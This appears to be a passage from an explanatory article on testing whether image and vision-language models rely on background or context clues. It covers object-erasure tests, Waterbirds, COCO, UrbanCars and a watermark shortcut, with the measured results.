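The researchers asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in an image. Their main test of context uses software to erase the object and leaves its surroundings in place, rather than swapping the background. If the software erases a keyboard from a desk but leaves the mouse and monitor, a model that relies on context may still report a keyboard. The control question uses the same edited image but asks about an unrelated object that is also absent, such as a giraffe. If a model wrongly answers yes to 40% of the first kind of question and 10% of the second, its reliance on context is 0.30, the difference between the two rates.

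A background swap tests whether a model recognises an object in unfamiliar surroundings, while erasing the object tests whether the model still predicts it from familiar surroundings alone. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

The control corrects for a tendency to answer yes to everything. It does not fully correct for poor erasing, because a leftover keyboard-shaped shadow suggests a keyboard and not a giraffe. An object detector run on the 100 edited images to check for such traces still found the erased object in 20 of them. Leaving out those 20 images lowered the average reliance of 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228. The traces had therefore inflated the scores, but the order of the models hardly changed. The detector could also have made mistakes, since a desk in the image might lead it to report a keyboard.

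In the placebo test mentioned earlier, the software erased patches of background about the size of an object. This changed the answers of two small models by 0.32 to 0.41 on a log-odds scale, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object the question was about. A change of 0.35 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 1.4, and a change of 3 multiplies them by about 20. But the answer should change when the object is erased, so the larger effect is mostly correct responses. The comparison shows that the software did little harm in general, but it doesn't show that the harm was small compared with the effect of context.

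In a separate experiment with Waterbirds, Mohammad and Younis swapped backgrounds. They pasted each bird onto a background of the other type or, as a control, a different background of the same type. Across ten models, including two versions of CLIP, the swaps barely changed accuracy. The models differed much more in how they handled misleading text on the image or a misleading hint in the question.

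This result suggests that the odd class names, more than the background, may explain CLIP's very low worst-group accuracy in Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds test. But the two studies are not directly comparable, and a small average change can hide larger changes in opposite directions.

### From edited images to ordinary photographs

Mohammad and Younis also checked whether reliance measured on edited images could predict mistakes on unedited ones. They asked 18 models 558 questions about photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Each question was about an object that the scene made likely but that was absent from the photograph. They compared the models' rankings on the two tests using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

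The correlation was 0.78. It was 0.77 after accounting for each model's general tendency to answer yes, and it rose to 0.89 after excluding the 20 images with traces of the erased object. Reliance measured on edited images therefore reflects behavior that also occurs with ordinary photographs. Five of the six methods that used the models' answers to the COCO questions were better predictors than this measure, but they had the advantage of running the models on the test images.

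Prediction was weaker on DASH-B, a set of web images that other researchers selected because they fooled vision-language models. The correlation with reliance on context was 0.59 across 30 models, and a model's general tendency to answer yes was a better predictor, at 0.70. For nine models that the researchers had held out, the correlation with reliance was 0.80 but fell to about zero after they controlled for that tendency. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but they provide no evidence that reliance on context improved the prediction beyond the tendency to answer yes.

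The study then used reliance to predict each model's error rate on a new set of questions:

predicted error = error without misleading context + reliance × share of questions with misleading context

A model with a reliance of 0.30 would make 1.5 extra mistakes per 100 questions if 5% of the questions were misleading, and 24 if 80% were. Similarly, a large background gap may have little effect on a system that rarely encounters unusual backgrounds.

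The researchers fixed their predictions in advance and tested them on new images for which about 80% of the questions were misleading. On the image collections OpenImages and Objects365, choosing the model with the lowest predicted error led to wrong answers on 18.8% of questions, compared with 30.4% when choosing by error without misleading context. They had also predicted an improvement on new COCO images, but the two methods were nearly tied there, at 6.4% and 6.6%.

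The predicted error rates on COCO were also far too high, averaging about 35% when the models actually made mistakes on fewer than 8% of questions. Most of COCO's supposedly misleading questions were easy, and all 21 models answered about 70% of them correctly. Edited images can therefore help rank models without showing how often they will fail in practice. The same caution applies to swapped backgrounds, because a cow on a random beach may be harder or easier to recognise than the cows in the unusual images a system will be given.

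### When accuracy does not drop

A model may still rely on backgrounds even if its measured background gap is near zero. If a test with 200 subjects finds a gap of 1 point with an interval of ± 5.4 points, the true gap could still be 6 points. The test backgrounds might also be too similar to the usual ones, or leave out the few that mislead the model. A positive control, such as the Waterbirds classifier trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, would show whether the test can detect a shortcut.

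Even when the background gap really is zero, a model can rely on other shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images. Each image has a car in the centre, another object to its right and a city or country background. In training, 95% of city cars, such as sedans, had a city background and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars, such as trucks, had country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

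The researchers compared ordinary training with four methods that use background labels to reduce reliance on the background. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a test set with the same mix of images as the training set.

| Training method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
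| DI | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| SUBG | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |

The models trained with DI and SUBG would pass a test that changed only the background. But the drop in accuracy caused by an unusual object more than doubled with DI and more than tripled with SUBG. All four methods still reduced the drop when both the background and the object were unusual. When the researchers used labels for the objects instead, reliance on the background increased.

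The first row also shows that one clue can make up for another. An unusual background alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and an unusual object alone by 11.3, but together they lowered it by 68.5, far more than the sum of about 26. When only the background was unusual, the model could still use the familiar object as a clue to the correct answer. A test that changes one clue at a time can therefore greatly underestimate how much a model depends on clues outside the subject, so it makes sense to include some images in a background test where the neighbouring objects change as well.

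Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that a background swap is not designed to detect. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. CLIP models were affected less, with gains of 12 to 16 points on cartons. A watermark can cover both the subject and the background, so part of it would stay on the subject when the background is swapped.

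A model's reliance on one clue is also a poor predictor of its reliance on another. In Mohammad and Younis's study, models that relied more on context did not consistently rely more on misleading text (correlation −0.34, 95% interval −0.76 to 0.20). *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP's internal features for ones that contributed unexpectedly to its answers and found more than 220 problem cases. Some involved misleading visual associations like those a background swap tests for, but others came from text in the image or from ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.
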